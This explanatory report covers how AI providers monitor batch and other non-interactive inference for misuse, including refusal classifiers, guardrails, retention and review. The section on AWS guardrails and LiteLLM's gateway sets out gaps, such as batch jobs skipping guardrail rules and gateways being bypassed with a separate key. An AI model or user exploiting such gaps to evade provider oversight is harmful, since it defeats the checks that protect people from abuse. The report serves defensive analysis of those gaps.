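# Misuse Monitoring of Batch and Other Non-Interactive AI Inference

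## How batch inference works and how providers watch for misuse

Inference means running a trained AI model on an input to produce an output, and batch inference means doing this for a large set of requests that don't need immediate answers. Most people use inference through a chat window, but providers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also sell it to businesses through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model and receive the answers. A customer who can wait may submit thousands of requests together, collect the answers some hours later and pay half the usual price. OpenAI was selling batches on those terms by April 2024, as the programmer Simon Willison noted in *OpenAI Batch API* (2024), and several competitors now do the same.

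Providers forbid certain uses of their models, such as writing malware or planning a weapon, and check traffic for signs of these uses. The question is whether they check batch jobs, and other work that runs without a user present, as closely as live requests.

In an interactive request, the sender waits for the answer, whether that sender is a person in a chat or a program making a live API call. In non-interactive inference, no person or program waits for the individual answer. Providers built the batch job for this purpose. It is a file of many independent requests that the provider queues and runs later, returning the results together. A request can reach a model through several access channels, including batch APIs, live APIs, chat apps, cloud platforms and resellers (services that pass other people's requests through their own accounts).

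### One batch job from start to finish

Suppose a retailer wants to use Anthropic's Claude models to write descriptions of 80,000 products. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Batch processing*, the retailer's software first builds a list of requests. Each request has a label of up to 64 characters, chosen by the retailer, and the same settings as a live request, including the model's name, the prompt and a cap on the length of the answer. One batch can hold up to 100,000 requests or 256 MB of data, whichever comes first.

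The software sends the list to Anthropic, which creates the batch and returns an identification code with the status "in progress". Anthropic then processes the requests as fast as demand allows. Each request is handled independently, so a failed request does not affect the others, and the model answers each one without access to the rest of the batch.

Meanwhile the retailer's software polls, checking every minute or so whether the batch has ended. Most batches finish within an hour. After 24 hours, any request that has not yet reached the model expires, and Anthropic does not charge for it. Once the batch ends, the retailer downloads a results file with one line per request, each marked as succeeded, errored, cancelled or expired. The lines may come back in any order, so each needs its label to match it to a request. The customer cannot edit a batch after submitting it, but can cancel it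 and keep any results Anthropic had already finished.

Batch inference costs half the live price. Providers charge by the token, a fragment of text usually a little shorter than a word. At Anthropic's batch rates, a full batch of 100,000 requests, each with 500 input tokens and 500 output tokens, costs about $600 on Claude Opus 5.5 and about $15 on the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5.

The other large sellers run much the same process with different limits. OpenAI's *Batch API* describes a process in which the customer uploads a file and then starts the job, and OpenAI validates the file before running it. Microsoft's *Getting started with Azure OpenAI batch deployments* describes the same pattern for OpenAI models on Azure. AWS's *Process multiple prompts with batch inference* says that customers place their files in their own Amazon storage and pick up the results there. AWS lists its quotas and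 prices separately. Google Cloud's *Batch inference with Gemini* lists the limits for Gemini models.

| Provider | Largest job | Time | Discount on live price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 100,000 requests or 256 MB | Most within 1 hour; unfinished requests expire at 24 hours | 50% |
| OpenAI | 50,000 requests, 200 MB | Within 24 hours, often sooner; unfinished requests expire | 50% |
| Google Cloud | 200,000 requests; 1 GB for a file in cloud storage | Up to 72 hours in the queue, then 24 hours running | 50% |
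| Microsoft | Depends on a quota of queued tokens | 24-hour target; late jobs keep running | 50% |
| AWS | Separate quota list | Customer polls or receives a notice | Separate price list |

Providers differ in what a single batch item may contain, and this matters more for monitoring than differences in file size. AWS does not allow tool calling in a batch, so each item is one prompt and one answer. Anthropic allows nearly everything its live API allows, including web search and running code. Because no connection has to stay open, a batch item at Anthropic can go through more rounds of tool use in one turn than a live request can, and an experimental setting raises the output limit from the usual 128,000 tokens to 300,000. Output of that length can take more than an hour to generate and gives a reviewer a lot to read.

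Batch inference also differs in volume. OpenAI gives batch its own rate limits, so batch work does not count against a customer's limits for live requests, and it lets a customer create up to 2,000 batches an hour. At 50,000 requests per batch, that is 100 million requests an hour, although a separate cap on queued tokens would presumably stop most customers well short of that.

Providers expect most batch work to be routine. OpenAI suggests running evaluations and classifying large datasets, and Anthropic adds product descriptions and content moderation. Some batch traffic is therefore safety work, which will contain plenty of offensive or harmful text for legitimate reasons.

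### Other work with nobody waiting

Several services are similar to batch but look quite different from the provider's side. OpenAI, for example, sells a slower tier called Flex processing at discounted batch prices. Instead of submitting a file of thousands of requests to be queued, the customer sends each one as an ordinary live request with one extra setting, and accepts a slow answer or, occasionally, a refusal for lack of capacity. OpenAI recommends Flex for much the same jobs as batch, such as model evaluations and other low-priority work.

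Background requests are for long tasks. The customer's software starts one, disconnects, and polls until the answer is ready, though a person may well be waiting for the result. OpenAI built the feature because its reasoning models can take several minutes on a hard problem, and a connection held open that long may break.

Scheduled pipelines are harder to classify. A media-monitoring firm might run a script at 2 a.m. every day that sends 5,000 articles to a live API, one call each, and writes the summaries into a database. The script waits for each answer, but no person does, and nobody may read the summaries for hours, if at all. The work is non-interactive in practice, yet the provider receives 5,000 ordinary live requests. It can guess from the hour, the volume and the similarity of the prompts that they are automated, but the requests don't have to be labeled that way. Conversely, a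 person can submit a batch as small as the sample in Anthropic's guide, which consists of two greetings, and read the answers as soon as they arrive.

Which API a request uses is thus a poor guide to whether anyone is waiting for the response. If a provider tightened its checks only on the batch API, a nightly script that calls the live API would be unaffected, and a comparison of "batch" with "live" traffic counts a good deal of automated work as live.

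Inference on one's own hardware is the extreme case, because no provider sees the prompts. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with suitable machines can then run the model offline. Of the safeguards a provider would apply, only the model's training to refuse harmful requests remains, and the person running the model can undo that with further training.

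### The layers a request meets

Providers use several layers of safeguards, so one may catch a request that another misses. Account checks take place before a request is made. OpenAI runs a reviewed access programme for its specialist cybersecurity models, and according to its *Cybersecurity checks*, an approval covers only a particular person or service, organisation and project, model, and product. Anthropic's *Safeguards* help collection includes identity verification and a Cyber Verification Program. Account checks can also allow providers to relax later safeguards. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes vetting some customers by hand and then exempting them from certain filters that their legitimate work would otherwise trigger.

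The next safeguard is the model's own ability to refuse requests. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the company's safety staff work with the teams that train the model, so that it learns to decline requests for malicious code or fraudulent content. Because refusal is part of the model, it also applies to batch requests. However, the model handles each request separately, so it can't refuse one because of what the others in the batch contain.

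Blocking classifiers are automated checks that can stop a request or block an answer before the customer receives it. Some examine the prompt before the model answers, and others examine the answer as it is generated. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Anthropic uses language models that monitor both inputs and outputs and cut off dangerous material. Classifiers can also trigger milder responses than a block. Anthropic, for example, sometimes adds instructions to the prompt to steer the answer away from harm. OpenAI may hold back a live answer while it runs further checks, and release it only if it passes. Microsoft evaluates prompts and answers in real time and filters them at set thresholds. All such classifiers are limited by speed and cost, because each check adds expense and, in a live channel, delay. Providers also have to keep the false positive rate low, which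 is the share of harmless requests that the classifiers wrongly flag.

An abuse monitoring log is the provider's record of prompts, answers and classifier results, kept to enforce its usage policy. It differs from application state, which is data the provider stores because a feature needs it to work. Batch jobs require application state. Anthropic, for example, has to hold the requests until it processes them and the results until the customer collects them. Storing this data does not mean that anyone examines it for abuse. How long each kind of record is kept, and who may open it, varies by provider and contract.

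Records matter because some misuse is not visible in any single exchange. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that the most sophisticated misuse can spread over many tasks, sessions and accounts, so checking each exchange and immediately discarding it will not catch such misuse. This is an argument against zero data retention (ZDR), an arrangement under which a provider keeps none of an approved customer's prompts and answers after responding. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how customers see its retention rules, but the argument holds regardless, because a provider cannot connect two events after deleting its record of the first.

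Offline review examines traffic after the model has answered. Anthropic notes that offline classifiers can outperform real-time ones because they don't face the same limits on delay and computing power. The company also summarises individual exchanges and analyses the summaries together, which it says helps it spot influence operations and other abuse that becomes apparent only across many exchanges. At Microsoft, authorised employees may review flagged prompts and answers and confirm or correct the automated verdict, but customers approved for modified abuse monitoring are exempt from human review.

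The last layer is enforcement against the account. When an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests to GPT-5, OpenAI returns errors and emails a warning. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model. It can also block a single end user if the organisation has labelled its requests by user. For suspicious cybersecurity activity, OpenAI may suspend a whole organisation that has not supplied these labels.

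### Checks by the provider and guardrails of the customer

All of these layers are checks that a provider runs on its customers. A customer guardrail, by contrast, is a filter that a customer sets up for its own application, usually to control what users can do with it. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* points to separate pages on OpenAI's own safeguards, then advises customers to protect their applications by running text through OpenAI's free moderation service, having a person review outputs, and making users register and log in. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* gives similar advice, including warning or suspending users who repeatedly break the rules.

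The two are easily confused because providers often supply the tools for both. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes filters for content such as hate, violence and attempts to trick the model. Amazon builds these filters, and the customer sets their strength. The two overlap even more in Google's Gemini API. Google's *Batch API* reference explains that customers can attach safety settings to each request, and that these replace Google's defaults for the harm categories they cover.

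A guardrail protects an honest company from abusive users, but it offers little protection against misuse by the company itself or by someone who has stolen its credentials, because whoever controls the account can leave the guardrail off. Whether a guardrail covers batch jobs is therefore very weak evidence of whether the provider is monitoring them.

### Four meanings of "monitored less"

People who suspect that batch jobs get less scrutiny may mean different things. Some may mean that batch jobs pass through fewer filters, because an automated check that runs on one channel doesn't run on another. Such gaps do exist, and not only between batch and live requests. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* covers a system that looks for AI agents straying from their users' instructions. The system monitors requests sent through OpenAI's Responses API but not those sent through its Chat Completions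 API, where other safety checks still apply. It is designed to detect wayward agents rather than abusive customers, but it shows that coverage can depend on the format of a request.

A provider that keeps less detailed records, or keeps them for less time, does not necessarily filter less. It may run every filter it has on a request and keep nothing afterwards, or keep a classifier's score without the text that produced it. It can also compensate for limited records with more filtering. For customers with zero data retention, OpenAI adds blocks on individual suspicious cybersecurity requests to its usual account-level measures. These customers have thinner records but heavier filtering, so whether OpenAI monitors them "less" depends on which of the two is meant.

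Slower review delays any response to a harmful answer. OpenAI warns that its misalignment monitor works after the fact, so an agent may have finished a harmful action before anyone flags it. For a batch, review can keep harmful output from the customer only if it happens before the download. If a job finishes in forty minutes and the review happens the next day, the customer already has the file.

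Finally, the provider may know less about the end user, the person for whom a request is made. OpenAI and Anthropic both let customers send a scrambled identifier for each user, but neither requires it. A customer could in principle label every item in an OpenAI batch file, since each line takes the same parameters as the matching live request. Google provides a label for this purpose, aimed at aggregators that pass on requests from many users. The retailer with 80,000 product descriptions has no end users to identify, but a reseller may have thousands, and the provider can tell them apart only if the reseller sends the labels.

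## Whether usage policies and safety filters apply to batch jobs

A provider's usage policy lists what customers may not do with its models. The rules generally concern the use itself, such as writing malware or running a fraud, so a line in a batch file can break them just as a chat message can. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for renting models from several developers, the rules include AWS's Acceptable Use Policy, its Service Terms and the policy of the company that made the model. AWS's warning that it may run automated checks for violations of any of these applies to Bedrock as a whole. On Azure, customers must make sure that the applications they build follow Microsoft's Code of Conduct, according to an October 2024 version of Microsoft's *Content filtering*.

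Exemptions depend mostly on who the customer is. Anthropic lifts certain filters for customers it has vetted, and Microsoft lets approved customers turn off its content filters. OpenAI's approvals for cybersecurity work come closest to a rule about channels, because each approval is tied to a particular product and may not extend to another.

Some rules matter more for batch jobs because the harm comes from volume. One glowing hotel review is harmless, but 50,000 of them under invented names are a manipulation campaign, and a batch job can write them overnight at half price. Distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger model's answers, also takes many thousands of prompts. Anthropic's commercial terms restrict the use of its models to develop competing ones, and its *Refusals and fallback* describes a classifier category for requests that could help with this. Such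 a classifier can stop a prompt about how to build a language model, but it is unlikely to stop an ordinary geography question whose answer will be used as training data, because nothing in the question reveals that purpose. The rule still applies to that question, but the provider can enforce it only by linking the question to many other requests.

Most of the public evidence on whether a filter actually runs on batch jobs comes from technical documentation. Documentation can show that a filter is present, for instance by giving the format in which a blocked item is returned, but it rarely reveals how strict the filter is on each channel or what share of harmful requests it catches there. For example, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026) advertises that the company's filters block "up to 88%" of harmful multimodal content. That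 figure is a best case for prompts and answers together, so it can't be used to compare live requests with batch jobs.

### Refusals in Anthropic's batches

Anthropic's documentation has the most direct evidence that filters run on batch jobs. Several recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, come with classifiers that can decline a request or cut off an answer partway through. On a live request, the customer's software then receives a response with "refusal" in the stop reason field, which records why the model stopped writing. The response usually also names one of five categories and gives a short explanation.

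| Category | What the request could do | Charge if refused before any output |
|---|---|---|
| cyber | Enable cyber harm, such as malware or exploit development | No |
| bio | Enable biological harm, such as dangerous lab methods | Yes |
| frontier_llm | Help to develop competing AI models | Yes |
| reasoning_extraction | Make the model copy its internal reasoning into the answer | Yes |
| general_harms | Break another part of the usage policy | No |

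A refused batch item returns the same stop reason and kind of details as a refused interactive request. Anthropic explains how to find classifier refusals in a batch results file, which is good evidence that its classifiers run on batch jobs. It is weaker evidence that they are equally strict with batch and interactive requests, since a refusal would look the same whatever threshold triggered it.

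Customers can easily miss these refusals. Anthropic's batch summary counts a request as "succeeded" if it produced any response, including a refusal. If the classifiers refused 400 of the retailer's 80,000 product descriptions, the summary would show 80,000 successes and no errors. Live refusals are also easy to miss because they arrive with HTTP status 200, the code for success, so software that watches for failed calls will not detect them. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* advises customers to track refusals separately from errors and to check batch results for them.

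Even a count of "refusal" stop reasons misses some refusals. When the model declines without a classifier stepping in, it writes something like "I can't help with that" and Anthropic returns this as a standard text answer. The customer has to check the text of the answers to find those refusals.

Anthropic can still see these refusals, since its own classifiers issue them, but the customer may not notice them. If a thief submitted batches with a company's API key, a burst of cyber refusals would be a useful warning, but only if the company's software opened the results and checked for refusals. A reseller trying to spot abusive users among its own customers has the same problem.

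Live and batch requests differ most clearly in what happens after a refusal. On most of the models with these classifiers, a live customer can turn on server-side fallback, which makes Anthropic's API retry a declined request on another Claude model. Anthropic recommends a fallback model for some categories, or the customer can name up to three models. Batches don't support fallback, and an item that asks for it fails with an error. Batch customers have to pick out refused items themselves and resubmit them to another model, either live or in a new batch. Batch refusals also don't earn fallback credit, which on live requests refunds part of the cost of moving a conversation to a second model.

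Batch customers get less lenient treatment here. This inconveniences both a biologist whose harmless request triggered the classifier and someone trying to evade it, although either could write a script to handle the retries.

Batch and streaming requests also differ when a classifier stops an answer partway. With streaming, the customer has already received the text written up to that point. Anthropic tells customers to discard it, an instruction an abuser would ignore. Batches don't stream, so Anthropic could remove the partial text before the customer downloads the results, but its batch instructions don't specify whether it does.

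Anthropic also charges for some refused requests to discourage probing. In three of the five categories, the customer pays for the input even if a classifier refuses the request before the model has written anything. The charge is meant to disrupt "attempts to circumvent Anthropic's safeguards at scale", and Anthropic chose categories in which it had measured few false positives as of September 2026. Anthropic lists no exception for batches, so the usual half-price rate presumably applies. At that rate, 100,000 refused prompts of 500 tokens each would cost about $100 on Claude Opus 5.5, compared with $200 for live requests. In the cyber category they would cost nothing, whether batched or live, presumably because legitimate security work triggers that classifier more often. Charges this small might deter a hobbyist but probably not a well-funded group.

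### Filter results on Azure and safety settings at Google

Microsoft's guide to Azure batch jobs includes a sample result with filter ratings for a harmless question about when the company was founded. The answer is rated "safe" for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. The prompt has the same four ratings, plus a check for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its rules. Filters evidently examined both the prompt and the answer.

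That sample dates from the summer of 2024 and uses OpenAI's Chat Completions format. The guide also has a November 2025 sample in the newer Responses format, in which the content filter field is empty. The filter may not have run, or Microsoft may not return ratings for batch items in this format. The guide doesn't explain the empty field, so the evidence for filtering is good for Chat Completions but inconclusive for Responses.

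Both samples involve innocent questions, so neither shows what happens to a blocked item. According to Microsoft's 2024 documentation, a live request whose prompt trips a filter returns an error with status 400. An answer that trips one comes back empty or cut short, with "content_filter" as the reason it ended. If batch items behave the same way, Azure would count a blocked prompt as a failure and record it in the job's error file, but would count a blocked answer as completed. An Azure customer who watched only the number of failures would then miss the blocked answers.

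How strictly Azure filters a batch job depends partly on the customer. In 2024 customers could choose, separately for prompts and answers, whether to block content of low severity and above, medium and above, or only high. They needed Microsoft's approval only to turn the filters off or to have them label content without blocking it. These settings apply to a deployment, which is a model the customer has set up under a chosen name, and batch jobs require their own type of deployment. A company could therefore use looser filters for its batch jobs than for its public chatbot without seeking approval. It might have a good reason to do so, since a job that sorts abusive comments has to be able to process them.

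According to the 2024 documentation, Azure still completed a request if its filtering system was down or could not finish in time, and it attached an error message stating that the contents had not been filtered. This makes some sense when a person is waiting for an answer, but a batch item could wait for the filter to recover. Microsoft's batch guide has no instructions for this case, and a customer who wanted to find unfiltered items would have to search the output for the error message.

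A live request may get weaker protection than a batch job in one respect. Azure offers an optional asynchronous filter for live streaming, which releases text to the customer before screening finishes. This makes the stream faster, but some harmful text may appear before the filter reacts. The option has no use in a batch job, which returns a file instead of a stream.

The models in these examples are OpenAI's, but Microsoft runs the filters, so the samples are not evidence about the batch API that OpenAI sells directly.

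Google lets customers choose safety settings for each item in a Gemini batch, which implies that it applies category filters to batch items. A single batch could contain some items with strict settings and others with loose ones. As with Azure's configurable filters, the person submitting the job has a good deal of control. The settings are useful to a company that wants to keep offensive text out of its product, but they show little about what checks Google makes on a customer who has deliberately loosened them.

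### Guardrails on AWS

Customers configure Amazon Bedrock Guardrails for their own use, so if the guardrails did not fully cover batch jobs, AWS could still be monitoring those jobs for abuse. The gap would matter to a bank or hospital that relies on guardrails to stop its own staff, or an intruder using a staff account, from misusing a model.

Bedrock's guardrail documentation centres on four live calls: InvokeModel, which takes requests in each model's own format; Converse, which takes a common format across models; and a streaming version of each. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, when one of these calls names a guardrail, Bedrock checks the prompt against all of the guardrail's policies in parallel. If the prompt fails, the customer receives a preset message instead of an answer. If it passes, Bedrock also checks the model's answer. If the answer violates a policy,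 Bedrock masks the sensitive details or substitutes the preset message; otherwise, it returns the answer unchanged.

An AWS batch job has no obvious field for naming a guardrail. According to AWS's *Create a batch inference job*, the customer must supply a job name, a model, a service role (the identity the job runs under) and the input and output file locations. Optional fields cover the input format, a time limit, tags, network settings and protection against submitting the same job twice.

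Customers might be able to get around this by specifying a guardrail in each record of a batch file. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock batch inference now supports the Converse API format* (2026) announced in February that customers can write batch files in the same format as live Converse requests, which can specify a guardrail. AWS presents the change as a way to simplify prompt management and make switching easier, and it is unclear whether Bedrock would act on a guardrail setting in a batch record.

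Bedrock also accepts requests in OpenAI's format, where the contrast between live and batch requests is sharper. AWS documents a setting that applies a guardrail to live requests in that format. The sample jobs in AWS's *Submit a batch of prompts with the OpenAI Batch API* specify a model, an input file and a service role, but no guardrail.

#### Checking the answers afterwards

In a November 2024 post, AWS suggested applying a guardrail after the batch had finished. The post, which HKU SPACE AI Hub reprinted as *Using responsible AI principles with Amazon Bedrock Batch Inference*, describes a company summarising call-centre transcripts. The company first adds instructions to each prompt, telling the model to leave out personal details and use neutral language. It then runs the batch and waits for the output file to arrive in its own storage. Finally, a script sends each summary to a separate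 guardrail service, which masks any remaining personal information.

The sample script makes 20 checks a minute to stay within the quota the post gives. At that rate, checking 100,000 answers takes about 83 hours, or roughly three and a half days, for a job that might itself have finished within one day. The post describes the script as a simple version that customers can adapt to their volume, and the figure is too old to show what Bedrock can do now. But it shows how a customer could save money by running a batch and then find that the safety check takes longer than the batch itself.

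The post is also moderate evidence that batch jobs could not use guardrails directly in 2024, since recommending a separate script would otherwise have been odd. However, AWS gave another reason for the design: checking only the answers costs less because summaries are shorter than transcripts.

The method is a weak defence against misuse, although it protects callers' privacy when an honest company follows every step. The unfiltered answers are in the customer's storage before the first check begins. The script also keeps each original beside its masked version, so an employee who wanted the unfiltered text could open the file and read it.

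#### Making a guardrail compulsory

A company can make a guardrail compulsory instead of relying on employees to use it. *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces policy based enforcement for responsible AI* (AWS, 2025) introduced a way to do this through AWS's permission system. An administrator writes a rule that lets staff call a model only if the request names a particular guardrail, and AWS rejects any other request. AWS announced the feature for "all Bedrock Invoke and Converse APIs" and did not mention batch jobs in that description.

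AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon Bedrock* suggests that administrators can't write a permission rule requiring a guardrail for batch jobs. Its table lists the conditions that administrators can attach to each action. InvokeModel and its streaming version have a condition for the guardrail, and Converse calls use the same permissions. Creating a batch job is a separate action, whose listed conditions concern only tags. The table covers permission to start a job, so another check could still apply once the job is running under its service role.

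Batch jobs appear to fall outside the rule because AWS gave them their own permission, rather than because nobody is waiting for the result. Bedrock has another asynchronous call, StartAsyncInvoke, which starts a task and lets the customer collect the result later. AWS authorises that call through the InvokeModel permission, so the guardrail condition is available for it.

An administrator who knows this can deny staff permission to create any batch jobs, but one who doesn't may leave a gap unknowingly. Suppose a hospital requires a guardrail on every live call but also lets its data team create batch jobs. Based on AWS's table, the live rule would not stop a member of that team from submitting the same prompts in a file without the guardrail.

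#### Account-wide enforcement since April 2026

In April 2026 AWS released a stronger control that might close the gap. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management* describes how a company can apply one guardrail to its whole organisation or a single account without specifying it in each request. If a request also specifies another guardrail, Bedrock enforces both, and the stricter setting applies where they overlap.

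AWS says that organisation-level enforcement applies to "every model invocation" and account-level enforcement to "all inference API calls". Read literally, these phrases include batch jobs, and AWS's technical name for a batch job is a "model invocation job".

AWS's instructions for using the feature are narrower, and name only the four live calls when explaining how to test that enforcement works. *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026), AWS's guide to the preview, also named only those calls and didn't mention batch jobs. The guide required staff roles to have permission to apply the enforced guardrail, and AWS's permissions table links that permission to the four live calls but not to creating batch jobs. This counts somewhat against the literal reading, but it isn't decisive, because AWS could enforce a guardrail on batch jobs in another way.

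The April announcement and the preview guide leave unclear whether this protection covers batch jobs, so a company should not assume that it does. To test this, an administrator could create a guardrail that blocks a harmless invented word, enforce it on a test account, and submit a batch in which some prompts contain the word. If the guardrail blocks one of those prompts in a live call but not in the batch, enforcement is not reaching batch jobs.

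Even on live calls, account-wide enforcement can be incomplete. Administrators can exclude particular models or choose a selective mode, in which Bedrock checks only the parts of a prompt that the caller has tagged. AWS recommends this mode when the company trusts callers to tag the right content, so it is a poor choice for callers who may be dishonest. The comprehensive mode checks everything, regardless of tags. A company would need to know which mode it uses before concluding that its live calls are better protected than its batches.

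### Filtering a batch before the provider receives it

A company can also check a batch file before sending it. LiteLLM makes a gateway, software that sits between a company's applications and the AI providers they use. LiteLLM's *Batch API Guardrails* describes a feature intended to stop users from moving content into a batch when a guardrail would have blocked it in a chat. LiteLLM sells a business version of its software, so it has a reason to emphasise this risk, and it offers no evidence that anyone has exploited it. But if a gateway inspects chat requests and not batch files, anyone blocked in chat can put the same prompt in a file.

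The gateway checks the file at upload, because that is the only time it has the contents. It checks each record as it would the equivalent live request. If a guardrail masks personal information in a record, the gateway submits the masked version. If a guardrail blocks a record, the gateway leaves it out and submits the rest. The user receives a list of the altered and omitted records with their line numbers. A record's own settings can't turn off the checks. If the guardrail service is unreachable, the gateway rejects the whole file, whereas Azure's live filter, as Microsoft described it in 2024, let the request through unfiltered.

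This arrangement checks only prompts, because the model hasn't produced any answers when the gateway scans the file. Guardrails designed to check only answers therefore can't run at that stage. A prompt that looks harmless but draws out a harmful answer would get past the gateway, and only the model's own refusal, the provider's filters or a later check by the customer could stop that answer. An employee with a separate API key can also bypass the gateway by sending the file straight to the provider.

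## What providers keep and review from batch jobs

A provider can later find a harmful request that got past its filters only if it kept some record. Batch jobs leave behind input and output files, so a provider may hold more text from a batch than from the same prompts sent live. How closely the provider examines that text depends more on the customer's contract and the model than on the batch format.

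### Retention periods at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI publishes retention periods for each API endpoint (an address that handles one kind of request). By default, it keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days, for both batch jobs and live requests. It can keep them longer if required by law or if needed to protect its services or other people from harm. OpenAI stores a batch's input and output files separately, until the customer deletes them or they reach an expiry date the customer set.

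Anthropic stores batch data for up to 29 days, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, and the customer can delete it earlier.

Special arrangements change these defaults. OpenAI offers approved customers zero data retention or a looser option called modified abuse monitoring. Both keep prompts and answers out of the abuse log, but under modified abuse monitoring, features can still store the data they need. Anthropic also offers zero data retention, except on its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models. It requires 30 days of retention for those models.

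| Provider and arrangement | Live request | Batch job | Date of document |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, default | Abuse log up to 30 days; the Responses API also stores answers for at least 30 days | Abuse log up to 30 days; files until deleted | Undated; late 2026 |
| OpenAI, modified abuse monitoring | No content in the abuse log; the Responses API may still store answers | No content in the abuse log; files until deleted | Undated; late 2026 |
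| OpenAI, zero data retention | No content in the abuse log or in storage | No content in the abuse log; files until deleted | Undated; late 2026 |
| Anthropic, default | Apparently 30 days | Batch data up to 29 days | Undated; second half of 2026 |
| Anthropic, zero data retention | Nothing after the response | Batch data up to 29 days, outside the arrangement | Undated; second half of 2026 |
| Anthropic, Covered Models | 30 days | Batch data up to 29 days; the 30-day rule has no stated exception for batches | In force from 9 June 2026 |

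Every row has exceptions. OpenAI scans uploaded images for child sexual abuse material and keeps suspected cases for manual review, even for customers with zero data retention. Anthropic may keep prompts and answers for up to two years if its automated safety systems flag them, whatever arrangement the customer has.

Ordinary customers leave similar records whether they use batches or live requests. The difference is largest for customers with zero data retention, whose batch jobs can leave more records than their live requests. For example, a bank with this arrangement leaves no stored text after a live call, but prompts it sends to Anthropic as a batch can remain in storage for four weeks.

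The bank may not notice, because Anthropic doesn't block the batch. It treats the job as the customer's choice to step outside the arrangement for that data. But if an organisation has set up Anthropic's API to meet HIPAA, the American health information law, the API returns an error when the organisation submits a batch. Fireworks, a company that hosts AI models for other businesses, blocks batches for customers who turn on its zero-retention setting, according to EconoTimes' *Fireworks’ Enterprise ZDR Setting Leaves Existing Batch Files in Place*. The setting doesn't erase batch files that customers uploaded earlier.

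### What Anthropic keeps by default

Anthropic's statements about ordinary live requests seem to conflict. It says it does not retain prompts and answers by default, except for Covered Models. But the option in its developer console that turns on retention is labeled "Standard data retention (30-day retention)", and Anthropic refers customers without a special arrangement to a separate commercial retention policy.

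The two statements are most likely about different kinds of storage. The "not retained by default" line comes from a list of commitments about what each API feature must store to work. An ordinary live call needs no stored text once the customer has the answer, so the feature itself stores none. The commercial policy covers what Anthropic keeps from its business customers generally, which can include records for enforcing its rules.

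Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* supports this reading. When Anthropic made 30-day retention compulsory for those models, it told customers that the change affected only organisations with zero data retention and that everyone else had nothing to configure. This suggests that Anthropic was already keeping some data from its ordinary customers, since the new rule would otherwise have been a change for them too.

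This is good evidence that Anthropic keeps ordinary customers' text, but it is less certain that it keeps the text for a full 30 days for every older model. A company with strict privacy obligations should rely on its contract.

### Why a stored file is not a reviewed log

A batch file and an abuse log can contain the same text, but the provider keeps them for different reasons and on different schedules. Suppose a fraud ring uploads 40,000 prompts for fake hotel reviews to OpenAI on 1 March, under the default terms. The abuse log will normally expire around the end of March, but OpenAI will still have the files in July if the ring never deletes them. If the ring deletes all the files on 2 March, the log can still remain for the rest of the month.

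The log is more useful to an investigator because the customer can't delete it. If it includes classifier results, the investigator can start with the suspicious items instead of reading 40,000 reviews. OpenAI may be able to open a stored batch file during an investigation, but its retention table doesn't describe routine searches of those files for abuse.

Providers can also review data without keeping a lasting copy. Microsoft described such a process for Azure in a 2025 version of its abuse monitoring guide. Classifiers first label harmful prompts and answers. A second system then scores the customer's pattern of use based on how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether the customer seems to be acting deliberately. Repeated jailbreak attempts, for instance, raise the score. Microsoft may then send a sample of the flagged material to a language model to check whether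 the first result was right. The abuse monitoring system doesn't store the prompts and answers that go through this automated review.

Microsoft uses human reviewers when the automated reviewer is unavailable or its confidence is too low. These employees work from secured computers and need a manager's approval for each period of access. Microsoft acknowledges that detection may be less accurate for customers with modified abuse monitoring, who are exempt from this human review. Providers rarely admit this so directly, although Microsoft doesn't estimate the size of any loss of accuracy.

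### OpenAI customers whose text stays out of the log

Modified abuse monitoring and zero data retention remove customer content from OpenAI's abuse logs on every endpoint, including batches. OpenAI lists the batch endpoint as ineligible for zero data retention, but "ineligible" here means that application state may remain. If a customer with zero data retention runs a batch, the batch's files stay in storage, but its prompts and answers do not appear in the abuse logs.

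The two arrangements exclude only customer content from the log, so OpenAI can presumably still record that a request triggered a classifier without keeping the request's text.

Customers need OpenAI's approval to use these controls. Approved customers become responsible for making sure that their users follow OpenAI's policies, and they take on any legal duties to moderate or report content. Shifting part of the monitoring to the customer is reasonable for a hospital with a compliance department but offers little protection if the customer is the abuser. Approved customers can set the controls for the whole organisation or for individual projects, so a single company may have some batches with full logs and others without.

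A company's location can also affect whether its prompts are logged. OpenAI lets customers choose the region where their data is stored, but to store it outside the United States they first need approval for either modified abuse monitoring or zero data retention, both of which keep prompts out of the log. A Japanese retailer that wants its batch files stored in Japan would need one of these arrangements. OpenAI supports batches in that region, so customers can run batch jobs under these controls.

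Background requests are closer to live ones in how long OpenAI keeps the data. OpenAI stores the response for about ten minutes so that the customer's software can collect it. For a project with modified abuse monitoring, OpenAI then deletes the response unless the customer has explicitly asked for longer storage. Nobody is waiting on an open connection for either a background request or a batch job, but a batch file stays until somebody deletes it.

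OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention or modified abuse monitoring for particular models, with advance written notice to the customer. One replacement is Private Retention with Private Safety Processing, formerly Eyes Off. Under it, OpenAI keeps the content in encrypted abuse logs on its own systems, and people don't review it unless the law requires them to. The other is Safety Retention, which OpenAI can impose to investigate or prevent severe risks. It lets OpenAI keep content that its classifiers flag and have people read it.

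OpenAI lists batches as ineligible for both replacements, while ordinary requests through its Chat Completions and Responses APIs are eligible. This could mean that the affected customer can't run batches on the model in question, which would rule out misuse by that route, or that batches are allowed under different terms, which might leave a gap in monitoring. OpenAI doesn't specify which in its table.

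### Anthropic's compulsory retention

Zero data retention makes it hard to detect misuse spread over many exchanges, and in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI chose different remedies.

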